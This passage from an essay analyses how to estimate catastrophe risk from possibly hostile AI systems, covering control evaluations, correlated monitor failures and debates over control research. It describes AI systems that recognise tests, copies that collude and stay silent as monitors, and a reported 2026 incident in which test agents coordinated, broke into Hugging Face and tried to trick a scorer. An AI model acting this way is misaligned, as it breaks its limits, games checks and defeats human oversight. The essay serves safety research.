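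Importance sampling, like the methods control researchers use, makes the bad behaviour frequent enough to measure, but it then corrects the estimate to reflect how the original model would answer that particular query. If the original model would behave well because it recognises the query as a test, the estimated risk will be very low, which is correct for the test but uninformative about real use. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned system might cause harm that their judge, another language model, does not recognise. They tested only single answers to single queries, not long tasks such as a month of programming by an AI agent.

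### Estimating risk without a failing example

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposal are the most ambitious about deception.

They want to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. They argue that a deceptive system would try to tell tests from real opportunities and would occasionally get it wrong, perhaps once in a trillion times. No red team would see that mistake. But a harmless system would make it far less often still, so a sufficiently sensitive estimate could tell the two apart.

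They propose studying the network's internal calculations instead of its outputs. Suppose a system acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 1 in 10^40, and researchers can calculate this without ever observing it. For a whole network, they would describe the typical signals in the first layer with a bell curve, find the best-fitting curve for the next layer, and continue until they reached a final layer that indicates whether a catastrophe occurs.

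The researchers acknowledge that this is far from working. In their experiments, it had not yet done better than importance sampling. They also give a simple example in which it fails. One layer computes an unpredictable yes or no from the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that no longer has a record of how the first was computed treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

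Even a working version of the proposal would miss some deception. It needs a detector that has at least some chance of recognising each catastrophe, and a description of the inputs that the system might receive. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the estimate would leave out any future opportunity that the system knew about but the red team could not imagine or reproduce. Of the three proposals, this is the only one aimed directly at a system that misbehaves on purpose, but it is also the furthest from producing a number that a company could use.

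### Doubts about precise figures

Some critics object to numerical estimates of catastrophe more generally. In a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental disaster ask people to examine how a catastrophe would happen before accepting "seemingly precise and empirical claims" about its probability. They say they have no special expertise in AI. They accept that it brings real risks, but expect most of these to come from people misusing it.

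Their best example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, the researchers ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. A probability for either route would depend heavily on an unexamined assumption.

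The criticism applies less to S, which rests on actual attacks, than to a general estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. But a control evaluation covers only the attack routes that the red team tries. A company might test two routes and find that each works 1% of the time, while a third that nobody considered would work 10% of the time. A hostile system that knows about the third route will choose it, so the true risk is 10% rather than the measured 1%.

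Littlewood and Strigini heard similar objections from engineers they respected, some of whom thought that putting numbers on design faults wasted money and encouraged self-delusion. The two replied in 2011 that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. The critics wanted better engineering practices instead, but showing that one set of practices is better than another requires arguing that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of the method that the calculation can show there is little reason for confidence in a system.

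Decision-makers also need an estimate of the risk, as well as an upper bound. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks get past an old monitor and none of 100 get past a new one. Both upper bounds are about 3%, but the new monitor is probably better. Its bound is high mainly because the company has tested it less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can mislead people in this way when they use them in later decisions, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative." A bound still seems right for a safety claim to a regulator, since the company has an interest in an optimistic estimate.

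When the evidence cannot support the required figure, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options besides not deploying the system. One is to change the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, operators could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate protection. The other option is to openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first, as a decision about acceptable risk. A company that has run 60 test attacks, all unsuccessful, can claim an attack success rate below 5%. It could run another 240 to try to reach 1%, give the system less access, or ask its board to accept 5%.

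## The case that a bounded risk is not enough for indefinite use

A board that accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe for this month's deployment will face the same decision next month. If it accepts that risk every month, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 14 months. At 1% a month this takes 69 months, and at 0.1% about 58 years. Better safeguards delay this point, but for any constant risk q above zero, the chance of getting through n deployments without a catastrophe is (1 − q)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

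### Risks with a finite sum

A company does not have to keep its risk constant. Let q1, q2, q3 and so on be the risks of successive deployments, all independent and all below 1. The chance of surviving every one of them is

(1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × (1 − q3) × …

and it is above zero only if the risks have a finite sum. The reason is that 1 − q is never larger than e^(−q). The chance of surviving the first n deployments is therefore at most e^(−(q1 + … + qn)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit.

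A finite sum is also enough to give the company some chance of surviving indefinitely. There must then be some deployment after which the remaining risks add up to less than 1/2. The chance that at least one of those later deployments leads to a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their risks, so the company has a better than even chance of surviving them all. It also has some chance of reaching them, because only finitely many deployments come first and none has a risk of 100%.

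Suppose the first deployment has a 1% risk of catastrophe and each later one has half the risk of the one before. These risks add up to 2%, so the company has about a 98% chance of never having a catastrophe, even if it keeps deploying indefinitely.

| Risk of successive deployments | Sum of all risks | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | Infinite | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
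| 1% divided by 1, 2, 3, … | Infinite | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0% |
| 1%, then a tenth lower each time | 10% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1%, then half as high each time | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Suppose a company's risk of catastrophe is 1% on its first deployment, 1/2 of 1% on its second, 1/3 of 1% on its third, and so on. The risk per deployment approaches zero, yet a catastrophe is certain eventually. However, it would take nearly 10^30 deployments for the company's chance of having avoided one to fall to one half. For more than 12,000 deployments, or a thousand years at one a month, its cumulative risk would be lower than that of a company that also starts at 1% but cuts its risk by a tenth each time. For a real company, the sum of the risks over the deployments it will actually do matters more than the sum over infinitely many.

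Halving is also hard to demonstrate. The tenth deployment would have a risk of about 1 in 51,000. By the rule of three, a company would need more than 150,000 test attacks with no successes to support that figure, and more than 150 million for the twentieth deployment.

All these risks apply only if the system is hostile. If a company keeps using one model that has a 10% chance of being hostile, its chance of avoiding a successful attack levels off at 90%, because a friendly model never attacks. But companies replace their models, and if each new one may be hostile independently of the earlier ones, the risk starts to build up again.

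### Slowing the risk or ending it

Cutting the risk per deployment from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the average number of deployments before a catastrophe by ten, and deploying half as often doubles the expected time before one. Both measures slow the accumulation of risk, but only removing its source stops it. A company can do that either by replacing untrusted models with ones whose intentions it can verify or by giving up dangerous models. If it made 24 monthly deployments at 1% risk each and then removed the source, it would have a 79% chance of never having a catastrophe, or 98% at 0.1%.

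The philosopher Toby Ord makes much the same distinction for humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which nobody could recover. He calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". In his account, humanity first has to get out of immediate danger and then build lasting safeguards so that new dangers do not put it back there. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes this account at length.

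In Ord's own example, humanity gets existential risk down to 1% per century and keeps it there. It would then last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. If it instead kept lowering that risk by a tenth each century, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore wants all generations to share a strict risk budget for the entire future. He thinks the reductions may be easier than they sound, because a good institution or discovery can lower the risk in many later centuries, and because humanity may eventually run out of dangerous technologies to invent.

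MichaelA points out that the risk per year does not have to keep falling if something else will limit the number of years. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only 1% over a trillion years, by which time the last stars may have died. Similarly, a small constant risk per deployment can keep the total risk low for a company that expects to make only a limited number of deployments.

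### Whether the risk will ever fall far enough

David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asks how valuable it is to survive one dangerous century if more follow. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4 times v at a risk of 20% per century and 999 times v at 0.1%.

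Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that may come after. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a higher risk is more likely to matter, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor.

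The rescue is worth far more if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Thorstad works out the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth if every dangerous century has a risk of 20%. In centuries of human life, it is:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
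|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing a present risk is highly valuable only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life after that, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time.

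Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that he gives few details about how. If all countries acted as one, for instance, they would take everybody's safety into account. But some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so this would make safety at most about twenty times as important to those countries. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall.

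The argument Thorstad takes most seriously is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society spends more on safety as it grows richer because extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, while the people most worried about extinction fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although every country would prefer others to pay for safety that benefits the whole world.

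Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by bringing civilisation under a single manager able to handle the other risks. He considers that question too difficult to address in the same paper. It is close to the main question for AI control, because control researchers also hope that AI will help end the danger.

### Total risk and risk per period

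Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) warns against judging a safety measure by its effect on the total risk over a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the enormous value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, in a scenario where humanity could last a billion years. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about 2 in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so Bostrom's reduction would require cutting the risk in each century by a factor of roughly 100,000.

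A company that runs 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% risk of failure, has a 0.004% chance of surviving them all. To raise that chance by one percentage point, it would have to cut the risk of each deployment to about 0.46%.

Nobody alive today controls the risks of distant centuries, so Thorstad regards long-term safety as a problem of cooperation between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of 1 in 10, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. They would have little reason to do so, and earlier generations could not punish them for refusing. An AI company's successors and competitors are in a similar position. One careless deployment with a 10% risk uses as much of a shared risk budget as 10,000 careful ones at 1 in 100,000 each.

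The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks Thorstad's corrections are too small to matter. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) suggests a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, perhaps with the help of very advanced AI, and a 10% chance of getting there without some other disaster first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe today only 100 times less valuable, which is a small reduction when some estimates of the number of possible future people have 52 zeros. This has some force as a reply about expected value, but it is no reason to feel safe, because the same figures leave a 99% chance that humanity never reaches that state.

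### Early systems and later ones

John Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger from AI lies in a period that control research does not cover. In his simplest model, early transformative AI is roughly as capable as a person and very useful for research. Superintelligence comes later and is much more capable. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system successfully schemes against people. But he expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone, with high probability, unless researchers first solve problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. On this view, control reduces the early risks but leaves a later risk that is close to 100%.

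Control researchers hope that early AI will help to solve those problems. Wentworth fears that it will produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. For example, a company might ask its AI how to make a superintelligence safe, get a plausible answer that it cannot test without building a superintelligence, and go ahead. The answer might be wrong because the AI flattered its users by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Even if the company had examined the AI closely and correctly concluded that it was not scheming, the answer could still be wrong.

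In this story, a control evaluation could accurately report S = 99.9% every month, because the early system never attacks anyone. The company could define catastrophe to include harm from later systems built on the early system's advice, but a red team cannot measure how often bad advice given honestly would lead to such harm.

Wentworth does not expect the methods to carry over to stronger systems either. He imagines a system whose reasoning is so long that its notes resemble the records of an entire society. A reviewer could read only a small fraction of them, and spot checks would not help much because the meaning of any passage would depend on so much else. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence does not help, since each generation of AI would then have to help make the next one safe.

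One reader replied by putting invented numbers into the model. The early risk is 10% and the later risk is 99%. Spending an extra billion dollars on control reduces the early risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment reduces the later risk to 98%. To survive, humanity has to get through both stages, so the chances multiply:

| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
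|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on each | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

The gain from alignment is 0.9 percentage points, 18 times the 0.05 from control, so anyone with only one billion dollars, or one career, should choose alignment. The reader concluded that both are excellent value and that the model is therefore no case against control research. That conclusion is right for a world with billions to spend on each.

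The factor comes from assuming that a billion dollars roughly halves the odds of failure in either stage, which means money always does more good where the risk is larger. That assumption might not be fair. Redwood Research claims that developers could control early systems without any fundamental breakthrough, while a billion dollars may buy very little progress on a problem that nobody understands. If the money reduced the later risk only from 99% to 98.94%, spending it on control would do about as much good.

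### Whether control could make things worse

Jan Kulveit goes further than Wentworth and argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control may raise the overall risk. With the numbers above, control raises the chance of surviving the early stage from 90% to 95%. If it also raised the later risk from 99% to just over 99.05%, the benefit would be gone. If it raised the later risk to 99.5%, humanity's chance of survival would fall from 0.9% to less than 0.5%.

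A commenter on Wentworth's essay described one way control could increase later risk. If control prevents minor disasters from early systems, it may also prevent the fright that would have made people careful with later ones. A defender of control answered that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI attempting something harmful, which could alarm people without anyone getting hurt. Another commenter hoped that controlled systems would help researchers produce convincing evidence that a race to superintelligence is dangerous, which would reduce the later risk.

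How worrying this is depends on how high the later risk already is. If it were 50% instead of 99%, control would have to raise it to about 52.6% before doing more harm than good. That increase is much larger than the one needed at 99%, and a few missed warnings seem less likely to cause it.

### Control for a limited period

Replying to Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but not a convincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research. He thinks it is clearly good to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming system as part of control, although his group had mostly studied how to prevent sudden disasters. He has not published a detailed estimate of how much all this matters, because that would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop.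 Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found where they disagreed but had not yet argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Because control is a temporary measure, Redwood Research wants companies to hold off on building wildly superintelligent systems as long as weaker ones can solve the most important problems. It expects that making such systems safe will require alignment or some other method that looks beyond the system's behaviour. One defender in the discussion suggested that companies could stop relying on control once controlled systems had helped to develop AI that is trustworthy and able to take over all human safety work, but not superintelligent.

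The time of perils in such a plan is measured in months, and the per-deployment safety probability S determines how long it can last. If a company is willing to run a total risk of 5%, it can do five monthly deployments at S = 99%, or 51 at S = 99.9%.

The plan also depends on several assumptions that no control evaluation tests. The work has to be good enough to end the period, and Wentworth's worry about slop applies fully to that work. The goal is a trustworthy system only slightly more capable than people, which is easier to achieve than aligning a superintelligence. A critic in the discussion withdrew part of an objection for that reason, but was still nervous about how anyone would come to trust the new system enough to stop monitoring it.

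The work also has to help safety more than it helps the development of stronger AI. A commenter named Lucius doubts that it will. Suppose safety researchers need 20 years to learn how to align a superintelligence and other researchers need 10 years to build one. If controlled AI makes everyone ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and building superintelligence takes one, so superintelligence still arrives first. A defender replied that a scheming system might prefer to sabotage safety research, where bad work is harder to notice, so preventing sabotage would help safety more than it helps the development of stronger AI. Lucius thinks the plan needs a pause in the development of superintelligence and would like supporters of control to say so.

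Shlegeris replied that control is one direction of research, not a complete plan, and that almost any plan for alignment without a pause has the same weakness. He is probably right, but the timing of the plan still depends on other people. Holding back works only if everyone able to build a superintelligence does it. If three companies each had an 80% chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all three did would be only 51%. A company with excellent safeguards could complete all its deployments without a catastrophe, and then suffer one along with everyone else because a competitor did not wait.

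## Whether failures in different tasks are independent

The 51% chance that three companies all hold back assumes that each decides independently. The formula S = (1 − p)^N likewise assumes that tasks fail independently, but this is nearly always false because real tasks share a model, a monitor and a team of reviewers. Whether the error makes S too high or too low depends mostly on how well the company knows p.

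### When the company knows the average risk

Suppose the company in the running example knows that its average risk per task is 1 in 100,000. If failures in different tasks are independent, S is 99.0%, as before.

Now suppose any flaw that lets one bad task through always lets ten through. For the average to stay the same, these groups of ten must be a tenth as common as single bad tasks were, so S rises to 99.9%. If all 1,000 tasks either fail together or pass together, S is 99.999%. S improves when bad tasks bunch together because ten catastrophes in one deployment count as one failure, even though the damage in a failed deployment may be ten times as great.

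The opposite pattern makes S slightly worse. If a hostile system makes only one attempt per deployment, two tasks never fail in the same month. The risk is then Np, or 1%, compared with 0.995% for independent tasks. No form of dependence can raise it above Np, which is the sum of the individual tasks' risks. Assuming independence is therefore harmless if a company knows p and Np is small.

### When the risk itself is uncertain

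In practice the company estimates p from tests, and a mistake in the estimate affects every task at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 1 in 100,000, as the company believes, and a 10% chance that the monitor has an undiscovered flaw and p is really 1 in 1,000. Then

S = 0.9 × 99.0% + 0.1 × 36.8% ≈ 93%

A company that used only the more likely value would report 99%. The average of the two values is about 1 in 9,200, eleven times the more likely one, which gives S = 90% in the formula. So independence is still a cautious assumption if the company uses the average, but the company risks overstating safety if it treats its best guess as a known rate.

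Shared uncertainty also affects the estimates for later months. After a month without a catastrophe, the chance that the monitor has the flaw falls from 10% to about 4%, and S for the next month rises to 96.5%. The chance of getting through a whole year is about 80%. Multiplying 93% by itself twelve times would give only 41%, because that calculation treats the flaw as a fresh 10% risk each month, when the monitor actually has it either all year or not at all. A month without a catastrophe is much less reassuring if the system is hostile and may be waiting for a better opportunity.

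### Whether there is a single rate

People often use the same formula to estimate how reliable an AI agent is, raising its success rate on one step to the power of the number of steps. This assumes that every step has the same success rate, and the evidence for this is weak.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed the simplest version, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would take to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks about a third as long, or 19 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, which would be 10 to 15 minutes for this agent. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably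 falls as a task goes on.

However, the same results could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate but differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these two explanations often cannot be distinguished using a curve of success against task length. Hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving the easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if no single task gets safer. The company's second month looks safer than its first for the same reason.

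Running each task twice helps show whether failure depends on the task or on chance. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, both runs would succeed 25% of the time if every run were a coin toss, but 50% of the time if the agent could always do half the tasks and never the other half. METR, which measures these task lengths, has published results for repeated runs. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the risk therefore seems to depend on the particular task.

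Zhao's own analysis finds no model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task. It suggests a rising rate for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The rate could also appear to rise only because human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI agent. Runs launched together may also share a faulty server, which would make their results more likely to agree.

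In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. They scored each task's consistency as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. All the models had low consistency, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

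The tasks behind these results differed from METR's, which may be why the results seem to contradict the 83% agreement in METR's data. METR's tasks range from very short to very long, so for any one model many are almost certain successes or almost certain failures. Neither set of results supports a single rate. Rabanser and colleagues measured whole tasks, so they did not test a rate per step directly, but their results show that two agents with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. One agent might always fail on the same 40% of tasks, while another has a 40% chance of failing on any task. The first is much easier to use safely, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

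Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that engineers' usual definition of reliability can yet apply to AI agents, because it requires a fixed range of tasks, fixed operating conditions and an agreed meaning of failure. An estimate of S requires specifying all three, but only for one deployment. The estimate can then be based on the sum of the individual tasks' risks instead of a single rate. If next month's work contains more of the tasks that this agent always gets wrong, last month's average failure rate will be too low.

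All this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. A hostile system's failure rate could vary even more from task to task, since it can choose which tasks to attack.

### Layers that miss the same things

S goes up when several tasks fail together, but it goes down when several safeguards fail together, because a catastrophe may require every safeguard to miss the same act.

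Suppose a company has two layers of monitoring, and each misses 10% of harmful acts. If they miss independently, both miss 1%. But suppose a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of code that neither layer understands. The shared cause makes both miss 2% of harmful acts. Each layer also misses another 8% for its own reasons, and these misses coincide 8% × 8% = 0.64% of the time. Together the layers miss about 2.6%. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it limits how much extra layers can help:

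| Layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

If a hostile system makes one attempt in the month and any missed attempt is catastrophic, S is 99% with two independent layers and 97.4% with two layers that have the shared weakness. Adding more layers with that weakness cannot raise S above 98%. The 2.6% miss rate is an average over all kinds of attempt, so a system that knew about the shared weakness would succeed more often.

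For AI monitors, a fifth may be too low. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong on 0.64% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge makes a mistake, the other makes it too about 60% of the time.

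Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the actual number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges r was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges made from smaller open models r was only 0.21, but they were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

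Using monitors from different companies may not make their failures much more independent. In this experiment, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models, regardless of developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of automated judge.

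Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap in mistakes between leading models and weaker ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy. The judges were choosing the better answer, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The overlap could be larger or smaller for deliberately concealed sabotage.

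### A copy as the reviewer

The conflict between a reviewer's skill and its independence is especially strong in untrusted monitoring. A company that has its most capable model write code wants a reviewer that understands the code well enough to notice sabotage. Human experts are expensive, and an older model that the company trusts may not be capable enough. Another copy of the model that wrote the code is cheap and exactly as capable.

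If the worker doesn't recognise that a certain function is unsafe, a copy used to check its work probably won't either, so the copy is a poor check on honest mistakes. Deliberate sabotage is different because the worker knows the flaw is there, and a copy is at least able to recognise it. But the copy might notice the flaw and not report it, because it has the same aims.

Suppose the copy catches 90% of the bad tasks in a test. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that in real use the copy would side with the worker and report nothing. On average it would then catch 72%. If a hostile worker makes three attempts, and each has an independent 72% chance of being caught, all three escape notice about 2% of the time. But a copy that sides with the worker does so every time. The true figure is

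0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × (10%)³ ≈ 20%

The risk of three unnoticed attempts is nine times what the company would calculate from the average. As with the flaw in the monitor, the uncertainty is about something all the tasks share, so it does not average out over more attempts. With more tests, the company could estimate the 90% more precisely, but it would learn little about the 20% if a copy that planned to side with the worker reviewed honestly during tests.

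### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents failing together happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages.

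OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on July 8, one with an impossible task noticed traces of the others on a shared internal system and left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the system as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

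One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and another passed it on to the rest. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. If each of the 533 agents active in that period had joined independently with a 20% chance, about 107 would have taken part, and almost certainly fewer than 140. At least 480 did, and about 700 took part over the whole incident. Many of the agents also stopped at the same time early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

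Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. An AI system classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. In fact it did not read them. The false belief had spread through the group, so hundreds of agents were working to get round a check that did not exist.

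Cooperation also let the agents do things that probably none of them could have done alone. Suppose, for example, that a break-in needs two discoveries, and each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, one of them has to make both discoveries, and the chance that any agent does is about 1 in 80,000. If they share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 11%, so the chance of getting both is about 1.3%, a thousand times higher than if they work alone. Tests of single agents would not have revealed this risk, because p itself depends on whether the agents can communicate.

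The incident shows that a company can be badly wrong to treat 1,200 tasks as 1,200 separate risks. It cannot show how often this happens, since investigators studied this evaluation because it went wrong. Some evidence suggests that it was not a fluke. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, and new agents set up others within days. OpenAI also said that agents had used such boards in training since May.

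One incident is also not enough to tell which shared factor mattered most. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had the same kind of task, the same false belief and a way to talk to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were also running with reduced safeguards and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that claim, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

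The agents coordinated in writing and only rarely reasoned about deceiving people. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the opponent in Redwood's conservative assumptions, whose copies can agree on a plan without communicating. It is slightly stronger evidence about whether copies report each other. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of the agents did. But nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors, and a model with that job might behave differently.

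The investigation depended on untrusted monitoring. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, including transcripts of its own copies. They found that it often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view without question. They did not catch it lying, but said they were not confident they would have noticed.

### What data would settle the question

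For ordinary failures, researchers need to repeat the same tasks many times, in batches launched separately, so that they can distinguish failures caused by difficult tasks from those caused by faulty servers. Zhao also wants experiments that observe the same task at several lengths, which is the only way to tell whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works.

A company that uses layers of safeguards should record which layers missed each of the red team's attempts, because a separate success rate for each layer cannot reveal a shared weakness. Finding one takes a fairly large test. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attempts. In 100 attempts, both would miss about one if their misses were independent and two or three if a fifth of their misses shared a cause, which is too small a difference to notice. In 1,000 attempts, the numbers would be about 10 and 26. The same records would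 show whether a copy of the working model, used as a monitor, overlooks more of that model's sabotage than a different model of similar ability does. They would not show whether the copy would collude with the working model outside the test.

Estimating S from incidents like the one in July requires the number of similar evaluations in which no agent attacked, which is missing. Suppose a company has run 100 evaluations of the same size, and 700 agents in total have attacked something. The estimate of S for the next evaluation is 99% if all 700 attacked in one evaluation, but close to zero if seven attacked in each. The average risk per agent is the same in both cases, so the company would have to publish the number of agents that attacked in each evaluation, including the zeros.

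## Whether catching a model ends its deployment

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, tightened its controls and carried on. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of leading to a catch, the total risk from repeated attempts is at most 4.8%, but only if the company ends the deployment permanently after the first catch. Whether it would do so depends on the company, and a red team does not measure that.

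### The cost of starting again

Suppose the company catches the system, repairs what it can and restarts it. If the repairs achieve nothing, the new round carries the same 4.8% risk as the old one. Ten rounds then carry a total risk of up to

1 − (20/21)^10 ≈ 39%

This is an upper limit, since the system might stop attacking. The total also depends heavily on what each repair does to the risk of the next round:

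| Effect of each repair | Risk over 2 rounds | Over 5 rounds | Over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Cuts it by a fifth | 8% | 15% | 19% |
| None | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 10% | 26% | 55% |

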